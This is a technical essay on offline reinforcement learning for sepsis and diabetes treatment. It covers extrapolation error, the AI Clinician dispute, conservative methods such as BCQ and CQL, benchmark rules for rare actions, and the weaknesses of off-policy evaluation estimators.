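A neural network estimates the value of an untried treatment by extrapolating from other treatments and patients. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) call the resulting mistake *extrapolation error* and demonstrate it with a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop.

In one experiment, two copies of the same algorithm learned from the same data at the same time. One copy generated the data by controlling a robot, while the other did not control it. The second copy performed much worse in every trial. In another experiment, the algorithm learned from a million steps recorded from an already trained controller. It soon chose actions that the controller would not have taken, and its value estimates grew without limit. It failed to learn the task even from perfect examples, because they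 contained no evidence that other actions were bad.

### Wrong treatments that researchers have found

When Gottesman and colleagues applied a standard algorithm to their sepsis data, the learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the most severe organ failure, which a clinician would recognise as absurd. Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively, and many die anyway. The data therefore showed poor results for aggressive treatment and almost no results for minimal treatment. The algorithm estimated that minimal treatment was better, and recommended it because its rule is to pick the treatment with the highest estimate.

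In a second experiment, the team let the algorithm decide only when to intubate patients (insert a breathing tube). It recommended intubation noticeably more often than the doctors did. The team found that it had learned to recognise patients who needed more care but had only one way to provide it. The excess disappeared when they added fluids and vasopressors to its choices. More records of intubation would not have helped, because the problem was the missing alternatives. This is a drawback of simplifying the question so that it needs less data, as the diuretic study did by reducing treatment to one yes-or-no choice a day.

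### The dispute over the AI Clinician

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published description, using data from 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors. About 40% of these patients died. The best learned policy had an estimated value of 40, compared with 15 to 20 for the doctors, which would mean mortality of about 30%.

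The team then examined the policy's recommendations for one patient. Between hours 20 and 35 of the stay, the patient's mean arterial pressure was below the recommended 65 mm Hg for long periods, and the policy recommended no treatment. Jeter and colleagues partly blame the four-hour windows in the original design, but those cannot explain their own result, because they used one-hour windows. They also point out that the reward depends only on survival, so the algorithm is not directly rewarded for correcting low blood pressure.

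Komorowski and colleagues replied that nobody could judge their system from one "cherry-picked" patient and a different model trained on different patients. The patient was also unusual, because the doctors had tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little increase in the vasopressor, presumably for a reason that the data do not show. They added that their system excluded rare decisions in order to prevent this kind of advice.

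I think the reply is right that a single patient cannot show how often the original system withheld treatment. But the concern doesn't depend on that patient, because Gottesman and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the AI Clinician paper, had seen a similar tendency across the sickest patients in much the same data.

The other criticism concerns a result in the AI Clinician's own paper, where a policy of never giving either drug scored higher than the doctors' practice for most of the 500 models the team built. Jeter and colleagues asked how leaving septic patients untreated could be better on average.

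Komorowski and colleagues answered that the score is misleading. Importance sampling can evaluate a no-drug policy only with data from patients who received no drugs, and these were the healthiest. Gottesman and colleagues had found the same result in their own data and given the same explanation. Komorowski's team argued that this bias had not shaped their policy, because it would have produced a policy that mostly recommended no treatment, whereas theirs recommended vasopressors more often than the doctors gave them.

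This explains why the no-drug policy scored well and shows that the scoring method could rank an obviously harmful policy above the doctors. Komorowski's team used that method to choose the final policy from the 500 candidates and to estimate its benefit. In their reply, they conceded that the system could have learned some incorrect decisions.

### Choosing only among recorded treatments

The simplest remedy is to forbid actions that the records do not contain. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup's *batch-constrained Q-learning* (BCQ) does this in the Bellman update by taking the highest value over only the actions recorded in the next state, rather than over all actions.

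The team proved that if each action in a state always has the same result, this policy does at least as well as the one that produced the data. One record is then enough to know what an action does. Patients respond differently to the same drug, so the guarantee does not apply to them. In the example above, each of the eight unusual treatments has six records, so a rule that requires only one would exclude none of them.

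Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, give a stricter version for problems with a fixed list of actions. It allows an action only if doctors chose it often enough compared with their most common choice:

$$\frac{\pi_b(a \mid s)}{\max_{a'} \pi_b(a' \mid s)} > \tau$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the estimated behaviour policy. If the threshold $\tau$ (tau) is 0, the method is ordinary Q-learning, and if it is 1, the method imitates the doctors. In the example, the ratio is 6/500, or 0.012, so a threshold of 0.1 would exclude all the unusual treatments.

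This rule measures how common a treatment is relative to the most common one, not how much evidence there is about it. With a threshold of 0.1, a treatment with 6 records passes if the most common one has 20, but a treatment with 500 records fails if the most common one has 10,000, even though 500 patients would give a fairly good estimate of mortality.

The team tested the method on Atari games, using 10 million steps recorded from a partly trained player that sometimes acted at random. Most of the other algorithms did worse than that player. BCQ did best, but it mostly matched the player's performance without the random moves, and the team compares it to a robust form of imitation.

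Other methods stay closer still to the recorded behaviour. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) keeps the doctors' probabilities for rare actions and changes only the rest. If doctors gave rare treatments to 9% of patients in a state, the new policy does the same and gives the other 91% the well-recorded treatment with the highest estimated value. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* trains a language model to imitate clinicians and propose likely doses, and a separate model picks the dose with the highest estimated long-term value.

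### Penalising unfamiliar treatments

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) allows every action but lowers the estimates of those that doctors seldom chose. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual training objective. Let $y$ be the ordinary Bellman estimate for an action and $\mu$ the policy that the algorithm is considering. For each recorded state, the algorithm minimises

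$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

The first part lowers the values of actions the new policy favours and raises those of actions the doctors favoured. The second part keeps each value close to the data. Levine and colleagues write that the data "anchor" the recorded actions, so the penalty mostly affects unfamiliar ones. The number $\alpha$ (alpha) sets the strength of the penalty.

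If the algorithm keeps a separate value for every pair, the solution is

$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

In the severe state above, 500 of the 548 patients (91%) received the usual treatment, and 6 (1.1%) received the unusual one, none of whom died. The penalty would be 0.1 × $\alpha$ if the new policy always chose the usual treatment and 90 × $\alpha$ if it always chose the unusual one.

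| | True survival | Estimate without penalty | $\alpha$ = 0.001 | $\alpha$ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual treatment | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Unusual treatment with no recorded deaths | 70% | 100% | 91% | 55% |

The algorithm chooses correctly with the larger $\alpha$ but still prefers the worse treatment with the smaller one. Kumar and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is large enough, the policy's estimated value is very unlikely to exceed its true value. With more records, a smaller $\alpha$ is enough. But the penalty doesn't depend on whether the treatment works. If an unusual treatment really saved 95% of patients and its records showed this, an $\alpha$ of 0.005 would still lower its estimated survival rate to 50%.

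An algorithm that is very cautious about rarely tried treatments can end up only imitating the doctors. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) reports that implicit Q-learning, which avoids evaluating unrecorded actions, merely copied the doctors in MIMIC-III sepsis data. Wanjari added a penalty that grows with the distance from the nearest recorded examples, and reports that the new policy went beyond copying. Its agreement with the doctors on final decisions was 86.4%, compared with 75% for the original method. These figures are odd, because the method described as copying the doctors agreed with them less. Agreement also doesn't show whether patients would do better.

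### What these methods inherit from the records

All these methods assume that the action labels are correct. In the earlier example, all 1,000 patients in a state received a vasopressor. If staff fail to record 30% of the treatments, 300 cases will be labelled as withholding the drug and 700 as giving it. The ratio of withholding to giving is then 0.43, which is above a BCQ threshold of 0.3. BCQ would therefore allow the policy to withhold the drug, and CQL would hardly penalise that action, although no doctor chose it.

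The methods also inherit the doctors' habits. Alif and colleagues measured the cost in a sepsis simulator where they could calculate the best possible policy. Death scores −1 and discharge +1. In one version, the simulated doctors usually chose the best treatment, and restricting the policy to well-recorded actions cost nothing. In another, they rarely gave antibiotics:

| Policy when doctors withhold antibiotics | Value |
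|---|---|
| The doctors' own | −0.23 |
| Best policy limited to well-recorded actions | −0.07 |
| Best policy without limits | 0.44 |

The restricted policy was better than the doctors but missed about three quarters of the possible improvement. No algorithm could have learned the rest from those records, because they contained too little information about the effects of antibiotics.

CQL can also do worse when the records include many poor decisions, because a penalty based on frequency favors common actions whether or not they are good. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed an expert's actions with random ones in two simulated robot tasks, and CQL's performance fell as the random share rose.

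Gottesman and colleagues accept that an algorithm cannot find a treatment no clinician ever tried, but they argue that it could help clinicians "mimic the best doctors at their best moments". This goal is more modest than discovering new treatments, though it could still help many patients where care varies as much as it does in sepsis.

### Showing the algorithm more rare treatments

Nambiar and colleagues tried to make CQL less cautious on the diabetes and sepsis data described earlier. Doctors left diabetes treatment unchanged at 51.2% of visits where it had not brought long-term blood sugar down to the 7% target. CQL would learn to do the same because "no change" is by far the most common action in the data.

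They address this with the resampling described earlier, which in its most aggressive version makes all actions equally common. Resampling raises $\pi_b$ for rare actions in the formula above, which reduces their penalty. The table gives importance sampling estimates averaged over three random divisions of the data, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Policy | Diabetes: same choice as doctors | Diabetes: stronger treatment when above target | Diabetes: estimated value | Sepsis: same choice as doctors | Sepsis: estimated value |
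|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 100% | 40.3% | −6.7 ± 3.5 | 100% | 0.095 ± 0.038 |
| Double Q-learning | 1.5% | 97.5% | −3.1 ± 1.6 | – | – |
| CQL, $\alpha$ = 1 | 62.5% | 37.8% | 3.7 ± 1.0 | 30.1% | 0.175 ± 0.018 |
| CQL, $\alpha$ = 0.1 | 50.7% | 57.5% | 5.5 ± 1.0 | 31.3% | 0.203 ± 0.075 |
| CQL, all actions equally common | 41.3% | 76.1% | 5.7 ± 0.4 | 25.3% | 0.210 ± 0.035 |

Without a penalty, double Q-learning's recommendations matched the doctors' choices at only 1.5% of visits, and they strengthened treatment at nearly every visit where blood sugar was too high. Patients with poor kidney function should not start a class of drugs called SGLT2 inhibitors, but the recommendations followed this safety rule at only 88.1% of the visits concerned, compared with 99.6% for CQL with $\alpha$ at 1.

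Resampling had the highest estimated value in both diseases, but reducing $\alpha$ to 0.1 did almost as well, and the differences are smaller than the standard deviations. Resampling also weakened some of the protection. The guidelines rule out adding a sulphonylurea, a drug that can cause dangerously low blood sugar, for patients over 70. The resampled policy complied at 93.1% of these visits, compared with 98.7% for CQL with $\alpha$ at 1. When the team enforced the safety rules by choosing the best permitted drug, the resampled policy's estimated value fell from 5.7 to 4.7, below that of a milder form of resampling.

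In the sepsis data, resampling made the policy recommend the highest doses of both fluid and vasopressor more often. These results cannot show whether this change corrected undertreatment or arose because patients given rare doses happened to do well.

### A random policy worth 0.78 or 0.01

Benchmarks built from records have the same problem. By default, *ICU-Sepsis* gives a rare action the average result of the more frequently recorded actions in that state (the *mean rule*). Its software also offers a *terminate rule*, under which any patient who receives a rare action dies. *ICU-Sepsis* rejects this second rule as artificial.

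In November 2026, Alif and colleagues showed that a policy's survival rate can depend heavily on which rule is used. A policy that picks among the 25 actions at random has a survival rate of 0.780 under the mean rule and 0.008 under the terminate rule. The doctors' own policy has rates of 0.782 and 0.416. A researcher using the mean rule, which is the default, would conclude that choosing at random is almost as good as following the doctors' policy.

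The random policy does so well because the mean rule turns each rare action into an average of common ones. This makes the policy equivalent to choosing at random among the roughly three well-recorded treatments in each state, which doctors had already judged suitable for such patients.

The team used both rules to set limits on survival. The terminate rule gives a lower bound, because no treatment can have a worse result than certain death. The mean rule gives an upper bound if rare actions have *no hidden benefit*, meaning that giving a rare treatment once, and then continuing with the policy, is no better than giving the average well-recorded treatment instead. The records contain too few cases of the rare treatments to confirm this assumption.

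There is also an upper bound that needs no assumption. It supposes that every patient who receives a rare treatment survives. For a policy $\pi$, let $p_\pi$ be the share of patients who would receive at least one rare treatment. Then

$$\text{highest possible survival} = \text{survival under the terminate rule} + p_\pi$$

For example, one version of BCQ gives a rare treatment to 13.3% of patients. Its overall survival rate would be 70.5% if all of those patients died, 80.2% if rare treatments worked as well as the average common one, and 83.8% if all of those patients lived.

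| Policy | Patients who get a rare treatment | Lower bound | Upper bound, no hidden benefit | Upper bound, no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only well-recorded actions | 0% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| BCQ, only well-recorded actions | 0% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| BCQ, all actions | 13.3% | 70.5% | 80.2% | 83.8% |
| Implicit Q-learning, all actions | 1.5% | 78.0% | 79.1% | 79.5% |
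| CQL, all actions | 3.6% | 76.2% | 78.5% | 79.8% |
| Doctors | 47.6% | 41.6% | 78.2% | 89.2% |
| Random | 98.9% | 0.8% | 78.0% | 99.7% |

The doctors' range is much wider than it needs to be. The records come from their own policy, and 77% of the patients survived, so their rare treatments must have been far less deadly than they are under the terminate rule. But doctors presumably chose these treatments for patients they expected to benefit, so the results don't show what would happen if a new policy gave the same treatments to other patients.

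### How many comparisons survive

One policy certainly beats another on the benchmark if its lower bound is higher than the other's upper bound. Alif and colleagues trained 20 kinds of algorithm on 50 simulated datasets and compared the resulting policies in pairs. Assuming that rare actions had no hidden benefit, 72.9% of comparisons had a definite winner. Without that assumption, 53.5% did.

In almost all of these comparisons, neither policy ever used a rare action, so the invented outcomes could not affect them. Among comparisons where at least one policy did, only 6.6% had a definite winner without the assumption, compared with 46.3% with it.

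The assumption has to hold almost exactly. When the team allowed for a tenth of the largest hidden benefit that each policy could have, the share of definite winners fell from 46.3% to 24.9%. For the version of BCQ that uses rare actions, this tenth is only 0.4 percentage points of survival. Some rare treatments could plausibly have a benefit that small, so I would not rely on the rankings that it overturns.

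In a separate set of 19 policies, the mean rule ranked that version of BCQ third, but its lower bound was too low to put it definitely above any of the others. Without the assumption, no policy definitely beat the doctors or even the random policy, because the records cannot rule out that some rare treatments work extremely well.

With exact probabilities, none of the definite rankings in the sepsis simulator was wrong, including the 41,907 that depended on the assumption of no hidden benefit. In another simulator, which the team designed so that rare actions were better than common ones, 2,342 of the 3,459 rankings that depended on the assumption were wrong. Rankings that did not depend on the assumption were never wrong in either simulator, as is mathematically guaranteed.

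In the sepsis simulator, the default rule wrongly ranked 60.5% of the pairs that the bounds could not rank, compared with 15.7% for the terminate rule. The simulator's rare actions were mostly harmful, which favours the terminate rule. The mean rule did better in simulators where rare actions were at least as good as common ones.

The benchmark also cannot show whether BCQ and CQL avoid rare actions too strongly. Under the mean rule, every policy that uses rare actions has the same survival rate as some policy that uses only common ones. Avoiding rare actions therefore never lowers the best possible score, even if those actions would help real patients.

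Alif and colleagues recommend that researchers report a range for every policy, along with the share of patients who would receive a rare treatment. They also recommend stating which rankings depend on the assumption of no hidden benefit and how large a hidden benefit would overturn each ranking.

These ranges account only for uncertainty about rare actions and treat the estimates for other actions as exact. In the sepsis simulator, the team built a benchmark from 2,000 patients with a minimum of five records per action. Five methods appeared to beat a version of implicit Q-learning, with average values of 0.444 to 0.453 against 0.440. Their true values were 0.364 to 0.422, against 0.431, and all 89 of their definite wins were wrong. None of these policies used a rare action. Their estimated values were too high because they chose actions that met the five-record minimum but had good results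 by chance. When the team widened the ranges enough to guarantee 95% confidence despite such errors, the ranges covered 94% of all possible values and could not rank any pair of policies.

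## Estimating a policy's value from records

Once an algorithm has produced a policy, researchers need to know how patients would fare if doctors followed it. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates this from records of the treatment doctors actually gave. It needs less data than finding the best policy does. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* points out, the records only have to cover the states and actions that this one policy would lead to.

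### Two estimates from the same patients

The earlier example of confounding by severity shows the two basic approaches. Doctors gave a drug to 800 of 1,000 severely ill patients, of whom 320 died, and to 200 of 1,000 mildly ill patients, of whom 16 died. If the target policy gives the drug to everyone, its true mortality is 24%. Among the patients who received the drug, 33.6% died, because most of them were severely ill.

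The *direct method* fits a model that predicts the outcome of each action in each state, then averages the predictions for the actions the policy would choose. Here the model predicts 40% mortality for severe illness and 8% for mild illness, which averages to 24%.

Importance sampling doesn't predict outcomes. It gives each patient a weight, equal to the policy's probability of choosing the recorded action divided by the doctors' probability. A severely ill patient who received the drug has a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and a mildly ill one has a weight of 1/0.2, or 5. Untreated patients have a weight of zero, because the policy would never leave anyone untreated. The estimate is

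$$\frac{320 \times 1.25 + 16 \times 5}{2{,}000} = 24\%$$

A *doubly robust* estimator starts with the model's prediction and uses the weighted patients to correct it:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat V(s_i) + w_i\big(r_i - \hat Q(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat V$ is the prediction for the policy's choice, $\hat Q$ is the prediction for the treatment the patient received, $r_i$ is the actual outcome and $w_i$ is the weight. Suppose the model ignores severity and predicts 33.6% mortality for everyone on the drug. It predicts 51.2 too few deaths among treated patients who were severely ill and 51.2 too many among those who were mildly ill. The correction is (1.25 × 51.2 − 5 × 51.2)/2,000, or −9.6 percentage points, which brings the estimate back to 24%.

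Estimates of the probability that doctors treat a patient can be wrong in the same way. A researcher who ignored severity would think doctors treated half of all patients and give every treated patient a weight of 2.

| Outcome model | Doctors' probabilities | Direct method | Importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Ignores severity | Correct | 33.6% | 24% | 24% |
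| Correct | Ignore severity | 24% | 33.6% | 24% |
| Ignores severity | Ignore severity | 33.6% | 33.6% | 33.6% |

The doubly robust estimate fails only when its model of outcomes and its model of clinicians' treatment choices are both wrong. But researchers usually build both models from the same state variables, so if those variables leave out severity of illness, both models will be wrong.

### From one decision to a whole stay

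Over a series of decisions, importance sampling multiplies the ratios from every step. With $G_i$ for a patient's total discounted reward and $w_{i,t}$ for the ratio at step $t$, Gottesman and colleagues give the estimate as

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,G_i \qquad\text{with}\qquad w_i = \prod_{t=0}^{T_i} w_{i,t}$$

These products can become very large. Suppose a policy always picks one action, and doctors choose that action half the time at each of 13 steps. A patient whose treatment matches the policy throughout has a weight of $2^{13}$, or 8,192, and everyone else has a weight of zero. A test set of 3,855 patients might contain no match, in which case the estimate is 0. If it contains one match and that patient survives, the estimate is 109, more than twice the highest value possible with Gottesman and colleagues' discount factor of 0.95.

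*Weighted* importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weighted estimate is an average of real outcomes, so it cannot leave the possible range. If the only matching patient survived, the estimate is 51, which means that nobody would die. That looks less absurd than 109, but it still depends on one patient. The estimate is also biased in small samples, though the bias shrinks as the number of patients grows.

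*Per-decision* versions of importance sampling multiply each reward only by the ratios up to that step, so later treatments do not affect the weight of an earlier reward. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* notes that this can reduce the variance of the estimate when stays are long. Per-decision weighting helps with diabetes, where each glucose reading can produce a reward. When the only reward is survival at the end, the unweighted per-decision estimate is the same as the ordinary importance sampling estimate.

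Fitted Q evaluation extends the direct method to a series of decisions. It starts with rough values and computes a target for every row of data:

$$y = r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,\hat Q(s',a')$$

It then fits a model that predicts $y$ from the state and action, and repeats both steps until the values settle. Unlike Q-learning, it averages over the actions the target policy would choose instead of taking the highest value, so it has no built-in tendency to pick out overestimates. Rhee cites a 2021 comparison by Tang and Wiens in which the method's ranking of policies had a correlation of 0.89 with the correct ranking. The values the learning algorithms assigned to their own policies had a correlation below 0.3 with the correct ranking.

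The doubly robust estimator for a series works backwards from the end of the stay, correcting the model's prediction at each step with that step's ratio, $w_t$:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}^{(t)} = \hat V(s_t) + w_t\Big(r_t + \gamma \hat V_{\text{DR}}^{(t+1)} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

Each correction contains the next one, so the ratios multiply here too. If the model is good, they multiply only small errors.

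| Estimator | What must be correct | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | The doctors' probabilities at every step | Estimates outside the possible range |
| Weighted importance sampling | The same | A plausible value that depends on very few patients |
| Fitted Q evaluation | The model of future reward, for every action the policy would take | Extrapolation to treatments with few records |
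| Doubly robust | Either the probabilities or the model | Both wrong, or huge weights on the model's errors |

All four also need correct action labels and no unmeasured confounding.

### How many patients an estimate is worth

Researchers calculate the *effective sample size*, which appeared in several earlier comparisons, from the weights:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

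In the drug example, 800 patients have a weight of 1.25 and 200 have a weight of 5. The weights add up to 2,000 and their squares to 6,250, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 2,000²/6,250, or 640. The 1,000 treated patients count as only 640 equally weighted patients because a fifth of them carry half the total weight.

For a policy that always picks one action, only patients whose treatment matched it at every step count. If doctors agree with it 60% of the time at each of 13 steps, the share of complete matches is $0.6^{13}$, or 0.13%. For the 19,275 patients in the data of Gottesman and colleagues, the numbers would be:

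| Agreement at each step | Histories that match throughout | Margin of error for mortality (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25 | 16 |
| 70% | 187 | 6 |
| 80% | 1,060 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 4,900 | 1.1 |
| 95% | 9,900 | 0.8 |

The margins are 95% intervals that assume a mortality of about 21% and equal weights. Estimates become less precise as a policy departs further from practice. If a policy agrees with doctors on 95% of decisions, its mortality can be estimated to within a percentage point, but it can improve care only through the other 5%. A policy that agrees on 60% of decisions could change care radically, but the estimate would be too imprecise to distinguish a mortality of 10% from one of 30%.

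Real stays differ in length, which makes the matches less representative. Suppose half the patients have 4 decisions and half have 22, keeping the average at 13. At 60% agreement, about 1,250 patients match at every decision, and practically all of them have short stays because they recovered or died quickly.

Gottesman and colleagues found this in their test set of 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy, and their stays lasted 3.7 steps instead of 13. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients, whose stays averaged 6 steps. The team calls these counts effective sample sizes, but they are upper limits, since unequal weights would reduce $n_{\text{eff}}$ further.

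The team suggests evaluating policies that give several actions some probability, so that fewer patients have a weight of zero. But the ratios still multiply across steps, which shrinks the effective sample size. For example, if a policy makes half of the recorded actions 50% more likely than doctors did and the other half 50% less likely, the effective sample size is 80% of the number of patients after one step and 5.5% after 13 steps.

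If doctors never chose an action, the weight has a zero in the denominator and is undefined. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) therefore computes the weights and the effective sample size to check whether the records cover each strategy for keeping or discharging patients.

### What wrong labels do to the matches

Importance sampling is very sensitive to labelling errors because it matches whole histories. If 5% of steps have the wrong action label, and the errors are independent, only $0.95^{13}$, or 51%, of 13-step histories have no errors.

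For the policy with 60% agreement and a treatment that is either given or not given, a step appears to match if the doctors agreed with the policy and the label is right, or if they disagreed and the label is wrong. With 5% of labels wrong, the apparent agreement is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 59%, close to the true 60%. But of the 25 patients who really match throughout, the estimator keeps about 13 and wrongly drops 12. It also keeps about 7 patients whose treatment differed from the policy at least once. About a third of the 20 patients used in the estimate should therefore have been excluded, and they can't be identified from their weights.

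Such errors affect fitted Q evaluation less because it uses individual rows, and 95% of them are correct. The wrong 5% still distort its value estimates.

### Four estimators on the same sepsis policies

To see whether these methods can distinguish good policies from bad ones, Gottesman and colleagues randomly split their sepsis patients into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and did this 50 times. Each time, they learned a policy from the training patients and estimated its value from the test patients. They used per-decision importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator, each with and without weighting.

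The unweighted estimates varied by many orders of magnitude more than the possible range of −100 to +100. A transition model built from the training data gave much steadier estimates, but they were the overoptimistic values of about 70 described earlier, which imply that no patient dies. The two weighted estimators gave realistic values, but the team warns that the huge variance of the unweighted estimates is also a reason to distrust the weighted ones, since both use the same few patients.

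They then compared the learned policy with the doctors' practice, a random policy and a policy of never giving either drug. With the weighted doubly robust estimator, the learned policy was the only one whose middle half of estimates lay entirely above the doctors' average. But this estimator uses the same kind of optimistic model, so its estimates are somewhat optimistic too. With weighted per-decision importance sampling, which uses no model, the learned policy no longer had an advantage, and the policy of never giving either drug scored highest, for the reason that Komorowski and colleagues gave in the dispute over the AI Clinician.

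Many papers support a policy with a simpler comparison, plotting mortality against the difference between the recommended dose and the dose given. The curve is often U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the two doses agree. The AI Clinician's paper reported this pattern. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for the random policy and the no-treatment policy and got the same shape. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

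For the no-treatment policy, the difference is the dose given, and sicker patients get higher doses and die more often. Other policies produce nearly the same curve unless they recommend the top dose band. A quarter of the doses are very large, so typical doses in the lower bands are close to zero on the scale of the plot, and the difference is again close to the dose given. A U-shaped curve is therefore not evidence that a policy is good.

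### When a random policy beats the doctors

*Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the choice of estimator and reward matters, again with MIMIC-III sepsis patients. It compared ten policies on nine measures, in 13 groups of patients, with three rewards and five random seeds, 17,550 evaluations in total. Four of the policies came from reinforcement learning, one imitated the doctors, and five were simple baselines, such as random doses, no drugs for anyone or the highest doses for everyone.

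The table shows results for a reward based on NEWS2, a bedside score of a patient's risk. The reward subtracts up to one point at each step, depending on the risk, and one more if the patient dies, so values closer to zero are better. The doctors' average return in the test data was −4.39. The F1 score measures agreement with the doctors' choices on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust | F1 score |
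|---|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 | 0.20 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 | 0.20 |
| Highest doses | −4.62 | −0.19 | 0.02 |
| Imitation of doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 | 0.31 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 | 0.06 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 | 0.33 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | −0.51 | 0.34 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −4.58 | −1.54 | 0.23 |

With weighted importance sampling, random doses score better than the doctors and three of the four learned policies. With the doubly robust estimator, every policy appears far better than the doctors, and giving everyone the highest doses comes second. The deep Q-network has the best score in the table on both estimators. It is ordinary Q-learning with a neural network and no protection against unfamiliar treatments, and it hardly ever agreed with the doctors. One of the simple baselines not shown in the table scored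 −3.78 with weighted importance sampling, better than any learned policy.

The importance sampling scores for giving no drugs and for batch-constrained Q-learning are identical to two decimal places. The same few patients probably dominate both estimates.

The reward also changed the ranking. The deep Q-network had the most wins with the NEWS2 reward, and conservative Q-learning had the most with the survival reward. With a reward based on organ failure scores, a policy that imitated the doctors had more wins than any of the learned policies. A research team could therefore make any of several algorithms look best through its choice of reward and estimator.

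Luo and colleagues trace part of the problem to the model of the doctors' behaviour, which was least accurate for actions that doctors rarely chose. Importance sampling gives those actions the most weight. If the model estimates 1% for an action whose true probability is 2%, the patient's weight doubles, whereas a one-point error at 80% changes the weight by about 1%. Calibrating the model, which adjusts its probabilities to match observed frequencies, made the largest importance ratios even larger, and some simple baselines still scored higher than the doctors.

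The team also reports a more hopeful result for patients whose risk fell quickly but fluctuated a lot. In this group, conservative Q-learning scored −1.90 with weighted importance sampling, compared with −3.41 for the doctors, and it agreed with the doctors slightly more than the imitation policy did. The team sees this as a sign that reinforcement learning could help particular groups of patients. But the team's own check is to include baselines that nobody would use on patients, and to distrust any estimator that scores them above the doctors. Weighted importance sampling fails that check in this group as well, because random doses scored −3.14.

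### Language-model policies with known probabilities

A language model normally recommends treatment in free text, which doesn't give a probability for each alternative dose. Importance sampling can't evaluate such a policy because it requires the probability that the policy assigns to the action the doctors took. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* solves this by restricting the model's answer to two digits from 0 to 4, one for the vasopressor band and one for the fluid band. The model's own probabilities for these digits give an exact probability for each of the 25 actions.

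The policy draws eight candidate actions from these probabilities, and a separate value model picks the one it ranks highest. For an action $a$, let $F(a)$ be the total probability of $a$ and all lower-ranked actions, and $F^{-}(a)$ the same total without $a$. The probability that the policy ends up choosing $a$ is

$$\pi(a) = F(a)^8 - F^{-}(a)^8$$

Suppose the language model gives three doses probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the value model ranks them in the opposite order. The final probabilities are 2%, 41% and 57%. The least likely dose has become the most likely, so the policy can move far from the doctors' practice at each step.

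The team evaluated the policy on 500 MIMIC-III patients whom they had kept out of training. Survival scores +1 and death −1, slightly discounted.

| Policy | Doubly robust (95% interval) | Fitted Q evaluation | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.667 (0.644 to 0.691) | 0.567 | 500 |
| Language model with selection | 0.881 (0.762 to 0.968) | 0.685 | 1.9 |
| Q-learning in the style of the AI Clinician | −0.517 (−0.695 to 1.105) | 0.646 | 1.0 |
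| Random | −1.498 (−1.996 to 0.838) | 0.395 | 1.0 |

The language-model policy scored higher than the doctors on both estimators, by 0.214 on the first (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). But its effective sample size is 1.9 patients out of 500, and one patient accounts for two thirds of the total weight. The team also had to cap 47% of the ratios between the policy's probabilities and the doctors'. The random policy's doubly robust value is below −1, which is impossible, and for two of the four policies, one estimator gives a positive value and the other a negative one.

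Agreement between the two estimators is weaker evidence than the team suggests. The team considers it more informative than either estimate alone because the estimators tend to fail in different ways. But the doubly robust estimate starts from the predictions of fitted Q evaluation, and its correction adds little independent evidence because the effective sample is so small. Zhao advises treating agreement between the estimators as a diagnostic, "not as permission to ignore their shared assumptions".

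The doctors' row allows a rough check of fitted Q evaluation. The true value of the doctors' policy is about 0.64, given 15.2% mortality and about ten steps per stay. Fitted Q evaluation estimates it at 0.567, which is about 0.07 too low. That error is more than half the 0.118 gain the method reports for the new policy. The error may be similar for both policies and cancel out, but this can't be confirmed from the records.

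An evaluation can lose data even when the policy stays close to the doctors' decisions. A small neural network that the team trained only to imitate the doctors had an effective sample size of 2.5, because small differences from the estimated behaviour policy at each step multiplied over a patient's stay.

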